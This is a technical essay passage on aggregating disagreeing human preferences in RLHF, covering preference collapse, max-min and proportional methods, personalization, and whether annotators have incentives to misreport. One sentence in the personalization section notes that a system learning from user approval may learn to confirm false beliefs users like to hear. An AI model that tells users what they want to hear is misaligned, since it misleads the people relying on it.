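All these results about disagreement assume that a unit of utility means the same thing for everyone. Choices can't establish this unless the developer knows each person's β. In the opening example, the 40% who favor b have a gap of 0.6 and β = 10. They would choose b just as often with a gap of 0.2 and β = 30, but that would mean they are more decisive and have no more at stake than anyone else. Average utility would then favor a by 0.04 instead of b by 0.12.

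Choices don't reveal the level of anyone's utility either, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* bases its argument for averages on this. Suppose one group values *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.3, and another values them at 0 and 0.6. A rule that favors the worst-off group chooses *b*. If we add 1 to both of the second group's utilities, the rule chooses *a*, even though nobody's choices have changed. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of utilities avoids this problem.

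Distortion itself depends on where the utility scale starts, because it is a ratio. If the larger group in the opening example values a and b at 0.2 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0 and 0.6, then b gives twice the average utility of a. Adding 0.4 to every utility reduces the ratio to 1.23, but the average loss from choosing a over b stays the same.

The remaining choice is how much weight to give each person. Gölz and colleagues limit everyone's utilities to the same range, which prevents one person with extreme preferences from outweighing everyone else, but also means that someone facing serious harm may count no more than someone with a strong taste in prose. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* treats equal weights as the natural default but calls the choice a social and policy question, and notes that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.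 Whitfill and Slocum's question about payment doesn't settle the weights either, because an extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

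## Can a model preserve disagreement instead of picking a winner?

A weighted average of people's utilities usually has a single best response, whatever the weights. A policy that maximizes the average gives that response every time, even if many people would choose another. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a developer could instead try to make the mix of responses reflect the mix of opinions.

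Ordinary RLHF preserves disagreement only in a special case. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B and 40% prefer B. The fitted reward gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model produces A and B equally often, the trained policy produces A 60% of the time when the KL penalty weight λ is 1. At λ = 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the policy produces A 98% of the time.

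### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the near-total loss of minority preferences. They trace it mainly to the reference model, and show that it can happen even when λ = 1 and the reward model is perfect. Most annotators in the example prefer A, but if the reference model produces A 10% of the time, the trained policy produces it only 14% of the time. If the reference model produces A 99% of the time, the trained policy produces B only 0.7% of the time.

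When the researchers sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. They suspect that response length explains the extreme probabilities, because each extra token makes an exact text less likely. If so, the measurement may exaggerate the collapse of opinions. The model could defend B half the time, using different wording each time, even if one particular long defense of B were a billion times less likely than one particular short defense of A.

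Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. The policy maximizes

E[r(x, y) − log π(y|x)].

The best policy here produces each response with probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), so it produces A 60% of the time. This follows from the same algebra that gave the optimal RLHF policy.

They also prove that this is essentially the only bonus that works, if the bonus depends only on a response's own probability. Call it R(π). At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR'(π) must be equal for all responses, or the policy could gain by moving probability between them. The target policy has r = log π plus a constant, so the derivative of πR(π) must be −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

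R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants don't affect which policy is best, so the bonus has to be −log π with a weight of exactly one.

The bonus worked badly on its own because nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the new objective doesn't stop the policy from producing them. The language model OPT-1.3B produced unreadable text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to responses the reference model was reasonably likely to produce, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

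The measure of success was the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preference between them. The revised method lowered this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama policy is still far from matching the reward model's preferences. If the reward model preferred one response 60–40, a policy that always produced the other would have a divergence of only 0.92. Llama's average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

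Even if a policy matched every comparison perfectly, how often it expressed each view would depend on how many wordings that view has. Suppose view A has one wording, view B has nine, and A wins 60% of comparisons with each wording of B. The policy would produce A only 14% of the time.

### Three requirements for a mix of responses

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, the 2025 paper that defends RLHF's majority properties, also proposes three requirements for a method that outputs a distribution over responses:

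- Preference matching applies when some distribution gives every pair of responses the same odds as the annotators' choices do. The method must then return that distribution.
- Preference equivalence requires equal probabilities for responses that the annotators treat symmetrically, such as the beach, the museum and the hike in the cycle with three equal groups.
- Group preference matching covers populations that no single Bradley-Terry model fits. It divides the annotators into groups that each fit one, finds the matching distribution for each group, and averages these distributions in proportion to group size.

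Two of the paper's definitions need repair. The paper calls two responses equally preferred if swapping their names gives an equivalent set of rankings. But renaming can always undo a swap, so this would make every pair equally preferred, including A and B in the 60–40 example. The definition should require a renaming that turns one response into the other and leaves the set of rankings unchanged.

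The result of group preference matching can depend on how the developer divides the annotators, although Xiao and colleagues state that it doesn't. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. They split 50–50 on every pair, so treating them as one group gives each response a probability of 1/3. Treating them as separate groups gives A and C a probability of 1/2 each and B zero. The division makes no difference if each group's full rankings, and not only its win rates, follow the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. The target is then each response's share of first choices, which the paper suggests as an approximation.

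The paper proves that a fitted reward model meets the first two requirements but can fail the third. In the color example, 60% of the group choose blue first and 40% choose red, so group preference matching requires those same shares. The fitted rewards instead give red the largest share, 51%.

These results apply to the reward model, with its scores converted to probabilities proportional to exp(r), but they don't establish how the trained policy behaves. A small λ can turn a 60–40 split into 98–2, and a reference model that favors one of the three trips breaks preference equivalence even though the trips have equal rewards.

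### Majority labels erase proportions

Copeland RLHF keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, so the proportions can't be recovered. Splits of 51–49, 60–40 and 99–1 produce identical training data. With λ = 1, a uniform reference model and the small penalty on large rewards from the earlier example (c = 0.1), the policy produces A 89% of the time in all three cases.

Xiao and colleagues suggest a different loss for learning proportions. If p and p' are the target probabilities of two responses, the first response counts as the winner with weight p/(p + p') and the second with the remaining weight. In the color example, blue would count as the winner over red with weight 0.6, whereas Copeland RLHF uses 1. But the developer has to know these probabilities first, which requires asking annotators for their favorite among all the responses.

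The two goals can conflict even over which response should be most common. Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them C, B, A. The other 20% like B best and split evenly over second place. B beats both A and C by 60% to 40%, so Copeland RLHF ranks it first, but a policy that produced each response in proportion to first choices would produce B least often.

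*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can always give a Condorcet winner 100% probability and also give every response some minimum fraction of its first-choice share. The 60–40 example is enough to show this, because the policy would have to produce A every time to meet the first condition and B some of the time to meet the second.

### What the alternatives promise

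A developer who doesn't want the majority to decide every response has three main options. The last column of the table assumes that everyone in the 60–40 example has the same amount at stake.

| Approach | Promise | Data needed | How often the policy produces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the worst-off group | The group served worst does as well as possible | Each group's rewards, on a common scale | 50% |
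| Represent groups in proportion | Each view appears roughly as often as people hold it | First choices, or win rates that limit what they could be | 60% |
| Personalize | Each user gets what suits her | Several answers from each annotator, and information about each user | Always for users who prefer A, never for the rest |

Suppose users have the same preferences as annotators, and each sees one response. Always producing A gives 60% of users the response they prefer. Producing A and B in proportion to their support lowers this to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and producing each half the time to protect the worst-off group lowers it to 50%.

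The case for proportional output is that it keeps minority views visible and, over many prompts, gives everyone the response they prefer some of the time, even though it doesn't satisfy more people on each prompt. Kim and colleagues point out that it is also more stable, because a small shift in opinion changes only a few responses.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first learns a separate reward for each hidden group of annotators, using expectation-maximization as EM-DPO does. It then trains one policy to maximize the average reward of the worst-off group, minus the usual KL penalty. *MPO* (2025) relates this objective to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. Maximizing the worst-off group's reward amounts to maximizing this sum when an opponent sees the policy and then chooses the weights that minimize the sum.

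Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with an impossibility theorem. It gives a lower limit on how far ordinary RLHF falls short of the best policy for a particular group, and the limit is higher for groups that are smaller or have more distinctive preferences. But any single policy, including one trained with their method, has this problem when groups want different things.

The movie-review experiment is a better argument for attending to the worst-off group. Most annotators cared only about positive sentiment, while a minority cared only about brevity. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity. A short, positive review would have satisfied both groups, so attending to the worst-off group could help the minority without making anyone else much worse off.

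When no such compromise exists, group size stops mattering. In the 60–40 example, the worst-off group does best when A and B are equally common, and would still do so if 99% of annotators preferred A. A developer who divides annotators into more groups can therefore give a few people a lot of influence.

The result also depends on comparing utilities between groups. Suppose the first group values A at 1 and B at 0, while the second values A at 0 and B at 0.5. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy produces A a third of the time, which gives both groups an average utility of 1/3. It produces B more often because the second group gains less from each response it likes.

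Chidambaram and colleagues instead use min-max regret to combine their policies for different annotator types into one. A group's regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that group, and the method minimizes the largest regret. In the same example, the combined policy produces A two thirds of the time, which leaves each group 1/3 short of its best outcome. Min-max regret therefore favors the group with more at stake, while the other fairness rule favors the group with less. An advantage of regret is that it stays the same when a constant is added to all of a group's utilities, so the developer doesn't need to know their level. But the developer still needs to know how large each group's gains and losses are.

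### Representing groups in proportion

Kim and colleagues assume that every annotator has a complete ranking of the responses, and try to produce each response in proportion to the share of annotators who rank it first. They do this without identifying groups or comparing the groups' utilities.

Pairwise win rates can't fully determine what share of annotators likes each response best. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and another ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody likes B best. If the rankings are instead B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits 50–50, but now nobody likes A best.

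Win rates do limit a response's share of first choices. Anyone who likes a response best would choose it over every rival, so its share can't exceed its lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues set the probability of each response to its limit divided by the sum of all the limits. In the color example, the limits are 60% for blue, 40% for red and 0% for green. They add up to 100%, so the policy matches the first choices exactly.

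In the example where B is a compromise, the limits are 40% for A, 60% for B and 40% for C. Dividing each limit by their total of 140% gives a policy that produces A and C 29% of the time each and B 43%. A and C each get 71% of their first-choice shares, while B gets more than twice its own.

The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on pairwise win rates can always give each response more than 2/M of its first-choice share. With 100 responses, that limit is 2% of the first-choice share.

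They tested the method on rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people, and on language models trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table's last column shows the lowest ratio of any response's share of the output to its share of support. For the expertise and style tests, the ratio is calculated for groups instead of responses. Perfect proportionality would give 1. The win rates are against random choice for movies and against the original model in the other tests.

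| Test | Method | Win rate | Lowest output relative to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Proportional | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Movies | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Movies | NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Favorite colors | Proportional | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Favorite colors | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | Proportional | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Level of expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Writing style | Proportional | 84.0% | 0.50 |
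| Writing style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The movie results show that the method works when the developer can set the probabilities directly. The language model results are less convincing. In the color test, at least one color appeared less than a tenth as often as its support warranted, and in the expertise test the method barely improved on DPO. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons for the last two tests and classified the trained models' responses, so these tests provide little evidence about disagreement between people.

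The lower win rates don't necessarily count against the method. In the 60–40 example, a policy that always produces A beats an even mix of A and B 55% of the time, while a 60–40 policy beats the same mix 51% of the time. Any policy that sometimes produces what the minority prefers will lose some of these comparisons.

Kim and colleagues can also shift the method toward the Condorcet winner by multiplying each weight by an exponential that favors responses with higher limits. In the movie test, this raised the win rate to 77.8%, the same as RLHF, and lowered the proportionality measure to zero. A developer can choose an intermediate setting, but has to decide how much win rate to give up for a more representative output.

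### Personalizing

Personalization is the only one of the three approaches that could give everyone in the 60–40 example what they want. A developer can train a policy for each type of annotator, as EM-DPO does, and then choose one for each user. The hard part is finding out what a new user wants. Until she reveals something about herself, the system needs a default policy, and the developer again has to choose between following the majority, favoring the worst-off group and producing outputs in proportion to preferences.

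A user can also say what she wants, which may be more reliable than inferring it from a few choices. If she asks for blunt criticism of her story, that settles how blunt the feedback should be in that conversation. But a personalized system that learns from her approval may also learn which false beliefs she likes to hear confirmed.

### When a split should not be reproduced

Preserving disagreement is a mistake when one side is wrong. Suppose 40% of annotators believe that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and prefer responses that agree. A model that matched those proportions would repeat the error 40% of the time. One that gave the two groups equal weight would repeat it half the time, and one that personalized its answers would repeat it to everyone who already believed it. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for preference matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer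 and depend on opinion.

A split can also come from noise. If all annotators think A is slightly better and each picks it 60% of the time, a policy that matches their choices gives everyone the worse response 40% of the time, even though no minority prefers it. Before reproducing a split, a developer would therefore need to ask the same annotators the same question several times to check that they really disagree.

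### When several responses are acceptable

Forced choices can also create the appearance of a conflict. Annotators may split 60–40 between two responses that all of them would be happy to receive. Either response would then serve everyone, so the developer could use both for variety without balancing one group against another.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts with more than one acceptable response. The prompts covered subjects such as religion, language and work, and each had three responses written by language models. Twenty Malaysian annotators judged each response on its own as acceptable or not, with three annotators per response. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three annotators. On 23 prompts (21%), at least two responses were each acceptable to all three.

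The 79% figure is less surprising than it looks, because annotators accepted 65% of all the responses they judged. If each judgment had been independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, and 18% would have had two or more with unanimous support. The figures therefore show that annotators often found several responses acceptable, but not that those responses reflected distinct cultural perspectives. The annotators' written reasons are better evidence of distinct perspectives, though the paper gives only a few examples.

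Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only the most accepted response hides the others from training. This argument applies better to RLHF with a small λ than to the reward model, which scores every response and can rate several highly. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model or a policy, so their study doesn't measure how many acceptable responses would disappear. But they are right that max-min and personalized methods don't solve the problem by themselves, because either can still settle on one response per prompt.

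Acceptability judgments could help a developer separate two decisions that comparisons combine. The developer could first exclude responses that are false, harmful or unacceptable to some group, then decide how to choose among the rest. This would need more labels, and the developer would still have to decide whose objection is enough to exclude a response.

Sometimes a better response removes the need to choose. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A model that alternated between the dates would give each user an incomplete answer, while a response that explained both would be accurate for everyone.

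## Do annotators have reason to answer honestly?

Whether a developer averages utilities, protects the worst-off group or represents groups in proportion, the result depends on what annotators choose to reveal. RLHF treats each label as a sincere report. But an annotator who cares how the trained model behaves may get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators. Suppose Ana and Ben judge two styles of feedback on a draft, and the developer trains the model to use the style with the higher average utility. Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth.

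| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben's utility | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Average if Ana pretends A is worth 0 to her | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If Ana and Ben both answer honestly, the model uses style A. If Ana pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the model uses style B. Her real utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls to 0.

Max-min training, which protects the worst-off annotator, doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose Ben values A at 0.5 and B at 0.375. Training then chooses A if both annotators are honest, but Ana can still get B by claiming that A is worth 0 to her, because this makes her look like the person A would serve worst.

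One dishonest annotator can greatly reduce the group's total utility when the others have mild preferences. Suppose ten annotators each value response A at 0.09 and B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. If annotators can report utilities up to 1, the eleventh can claim that B is worth 1 to her, which outweighs the others' total of 0.9 for A. The group's real total utility then falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

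### Exaggerating through comparisons

Annotators can exaggerate their preferences through their choices, even though they don't normally report utilities. Suppose three of five annotators slightly prefer A and each pick it 60% of the time, while the other two prefer B more strongly and pick A 30% of the time. A wins 48% of comparisons. If one of the first three starts picking A every time, A's win rate rises to 56% and the fitted reward ranks A first.

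An annotator who always picks the response she prefers hasn't lied in any single comparison, but under the Bradley-Terry model, her perfect consistency looks like an extreme preference. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that in their model of pooled RLHF, an annotator always gains by exaggerating further, so no report is extreme enough to be optimal.

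They also prove that this incentive disappears if annotators never make mistakes, because their choices then reveal only which response they prefer. However, the result applies to a model that chooses between the same pairs of responses in use as in training, with the fitted probabilities. Annotators can still gain by lying if the policy always produces the top-ranked response. In the earlier color example, red finishes ahead of blue by 7 wins to 6. If two of the three annotators who like blue best falsely pick green over red, red drops to 5 wins and blue comes first.

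### When honesty is the best strategy

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a result she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe an equivalent condition. For each annotator, the others' reports alone must determine a menu of possible results, and the method must use her own report only to pick her favorite from that menu.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that strategyproof voting rules are very limited. Their theorem concerns a single winner, unlike Arrow's, which concerns a group ranking. It applies to any rule that meets three conditions:

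- It picks one winner from people's rankings, without using chance.
- It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- At least three options can win.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers deterministic voting rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings, allow any ranking, and have at least three possible winners. If such a rule is strategyproof, meaning no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's favorite among the options that can win always wins. The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options, because it requires at least three possible winners.

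That condition applies to language models, since most prompts have countless possible responses, but the first condition does not, because a policy can produce different responses at random. Gibbard extended his analysis to lotteries in 1977 and showed that every strategyproof lottery based on rankings must be a random mix of rules in which only one person's ranking matters and rules in which only two fixed options can win.

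Whether the second condition carries over depends on the features that determine people's utilities. If every response has its own feature, any ranking is possible. If utilities depend on a few shared features, some rankings can't occur, and Wojtowicz and colleagues note that this allows more strategyproof methods. For example, a developer could settle each choice between two responses by a separate majority vote. Nobody has a complete list of the strategyproof methods for people who maximize expected utility, even for lotteries over a finite set of options.

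### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show how much average utility a strategyproof method may have to give up. Suppose each of five annotators has a different favorite response, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, and all five value a compromise response at 0.99. The best policy produces the compromise, but a dictatorship produces one annotator's favorite, which lowers average utility from 0.99 to about 0.2.

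With k annotators, the worst-case loss is at least (k − 1)/k on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method achieves at most 1/k of the best average utility. More comparisons don't help, because annotators still have an incentive to misreport.

The proof is sound for methods that don't use chance, but its extension to random policies wrongly assumes that when only one person's ranking matters, the method always picks her favorite. A method could instead draw an annotator at random and toss a coin between her top two responses. This is also strategyproof and achieves an average of about 0.6 in the example. If each annotator had two private favorites ahead of the compromise, the average would fall back to 0.2, so the bound may still hold for random policies, but it needs a different proof.

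### A median of rewards

To do better, a developer has to assume something about people's preferences. Suppose three annotators want answers of 100, 200 and 600 words, and each likes an answer less the further it is from her ideal. If the developer uses the mean, honest answers give 300 words, but the third annotator can get her ideal 600 by claiming to want 1,500. With the median, she gets 200 words whether she asks for 600 or 1,500.

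Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. It estimates each annotator's weights separately from her own comparisons, along with a range of plausible values.
2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across annotators, and repeats this for every combination of plausible values.
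3. It chooses the policy with the highest reward under the least favorable of these medians.

The guarantee requires that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The best policy then makes a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if its median weight is negative. An annotator with a positive weight gains nothing by claiming a larger one, because her true weight already counts toward a positive median.

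This assumption is hard to satisfy. More detail usually makes an answer longer, and *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining preferences, notes that a very helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk of harm. When features trade off like this, the sizes of the median weights matter as well as their signs, and annotators may again gain by exaggerating their preferences.

If the developer observed everyone's weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof. With estimated weights it is only approximately so, because an estimation error can change the sign of a median. The most an annotator can gain by misreporting is, with high probability, at most proportional to

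κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she makes, and κ measures how poorly her comparisons cover the possible policies. (This leaves out a logarithmic term.) Making four times as many comparisons therefore halves the bound. The data have to cover every policy that a false report could produce, and not only the best one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the policy approaches the highest possible average utility as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. Their bound on the shortfall has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). If the number of annotators doubles, each must therefore make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

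The first part relies on a lemma that the median weight approaches the mean, which is false for skewed populations. Suppose 60% of annotators give warmth a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34, so warmth raises average utility. But the median is −0.1, so the method makes the model as cold as possible, and adding more annotators wouldn't correct this.

### Random dictatorship

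Wojtowicz and colleagues take the annotators' reported preferences as given, leaving aside how to estimate them from noisy comparisons. They summarize a model by its impact, a list of how much its choices raise or lower each feature on average, compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the weight she gives the feature. The achievable impacts form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of them is also achievable, at least as a limit.

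In a random dictatorship, the developer draws an annotator at random and does what that annotator would like best. This is strategyproof if the developer fixes the odds in advance, because an annotator's report matters only if she is drawn, and she then does best by reporting her true favorite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the developer doesn't need a separate model for every annotator, since one model can give each of them the same expected welfare as the random draw, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. If A and B are the only options and 60% of annotators prefer A, the single model produces A 60% of the time.

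Unlike the median method, random dictatorship doesn't require the developer to control each feature independently. But both methods ignore how strongly annotators feel, because annotators could exaggerate it. Suppose one annotator in ten prefers A by 10 and the other nine prefer B by 1. A is better on average, but random dictatorship produces B 90% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The median method would produce B every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best achievable welfare can exceed the welfare under random dictatorship by any factor.

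They also calculated the loss on four datasets of people's choices. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people who chose each of the two options.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Distributing donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

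The losses are far from the worst case, and they are smaller where people agree more. They are measured against the best possible model for honest annotators, which ordinary RLHF doesn't produce either. In the analysis by Wojtowicz and colleagues, RLHF amounts to a random dictatorship when annotators make no mistakes and each supplies the same share of the labels for every pair. So a developer who switched from RLHF might lose much less than 26%.

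### Paying for honest answers

Payments can change an annotator's incentives while still taking into account how strong her preferences are. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) studies groups that report rewards to a developer who maximizes total welfare, and finds that without payments, the groups usually gain by misreporting. A standard remedy is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss her report causes everyone else.

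In the first example, Ana pays nothing if she is honest, because Ben gets style A with or without her. If she lies, Ben loses 0.5, so she pays 0.5. This reduces her utility from 0.75 to 0.25, less than the 0.5 she gets by being honest. But the scheme requires measuring utility in money, and it charges annotators for taking part, whereas developers normally pay them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

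*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also lists peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, which pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. These methods can reward honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check. They suit annotators who want to earn money, but a small bonus may not sway someone who cares strongly about what the model will say.

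### Who has something to gain?

Paid annotators usually have little reason to steer the model. They may never use it, and if 40 annotators split the work equally, each can change a pooled win rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. An annotator could have more influence on a rare topic where she supplies most of the labels.

Annotators have a stronger reason to give the answers their employer wants than to answer honestly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT's annotators as a proxy for their own preferences. The soft cutoff for hiring was 75% agreement with the researchers. An annotator who suppresses her own opinion to keep such a job is doing what the developer asked, but her labels would be misleading evidence of what people like her prefer.

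Users have more at stake, and developers have less control over them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers aren't feasible for anonymous users. It proposes showing users responses from two models, one known to be better, and judging each user's reliability by their choices. This can expose careless users, but someone with an agenda could answer most questions sincerely and lie only about the topic she wants to influence.

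Experimental evidence suggests that people adapt their feedback when they expect it to affect them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player. Those who learned that its algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those who learned that it mainly tracked listening time. People also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported adapting their behavior on real platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it.

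These people were shaping their own recommendations, often to help the algorithm learn their tastes. With a shared model, a user would be trying to change what everyone gets, and she would usually have very little influence unless she coordinated with others. An and Du describe annotators and users as an electorate with possible reasons to steer a model, but neither their paper nor the other works discussed here report anyone misreporting preferences to manipulate RLHF.

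Public consultations could create stronger incentives to answer dishonestly, because they tend to attract people who care about the outcome and may involve few participants. The food donation data come from 19 stakeholders in a real program, who each made 45 comparisons. With equal weights, each person has about 5% of the influence, and someone whose organization receives food could benefit from overstating the importance of whatever favors it. Random dictatorship would remove that incentive but lose 31% of the best achievable welfare. We can't tell from the data whether that loss is justified, because they don't include what the stakeholders would have chosen with nothing to gain.
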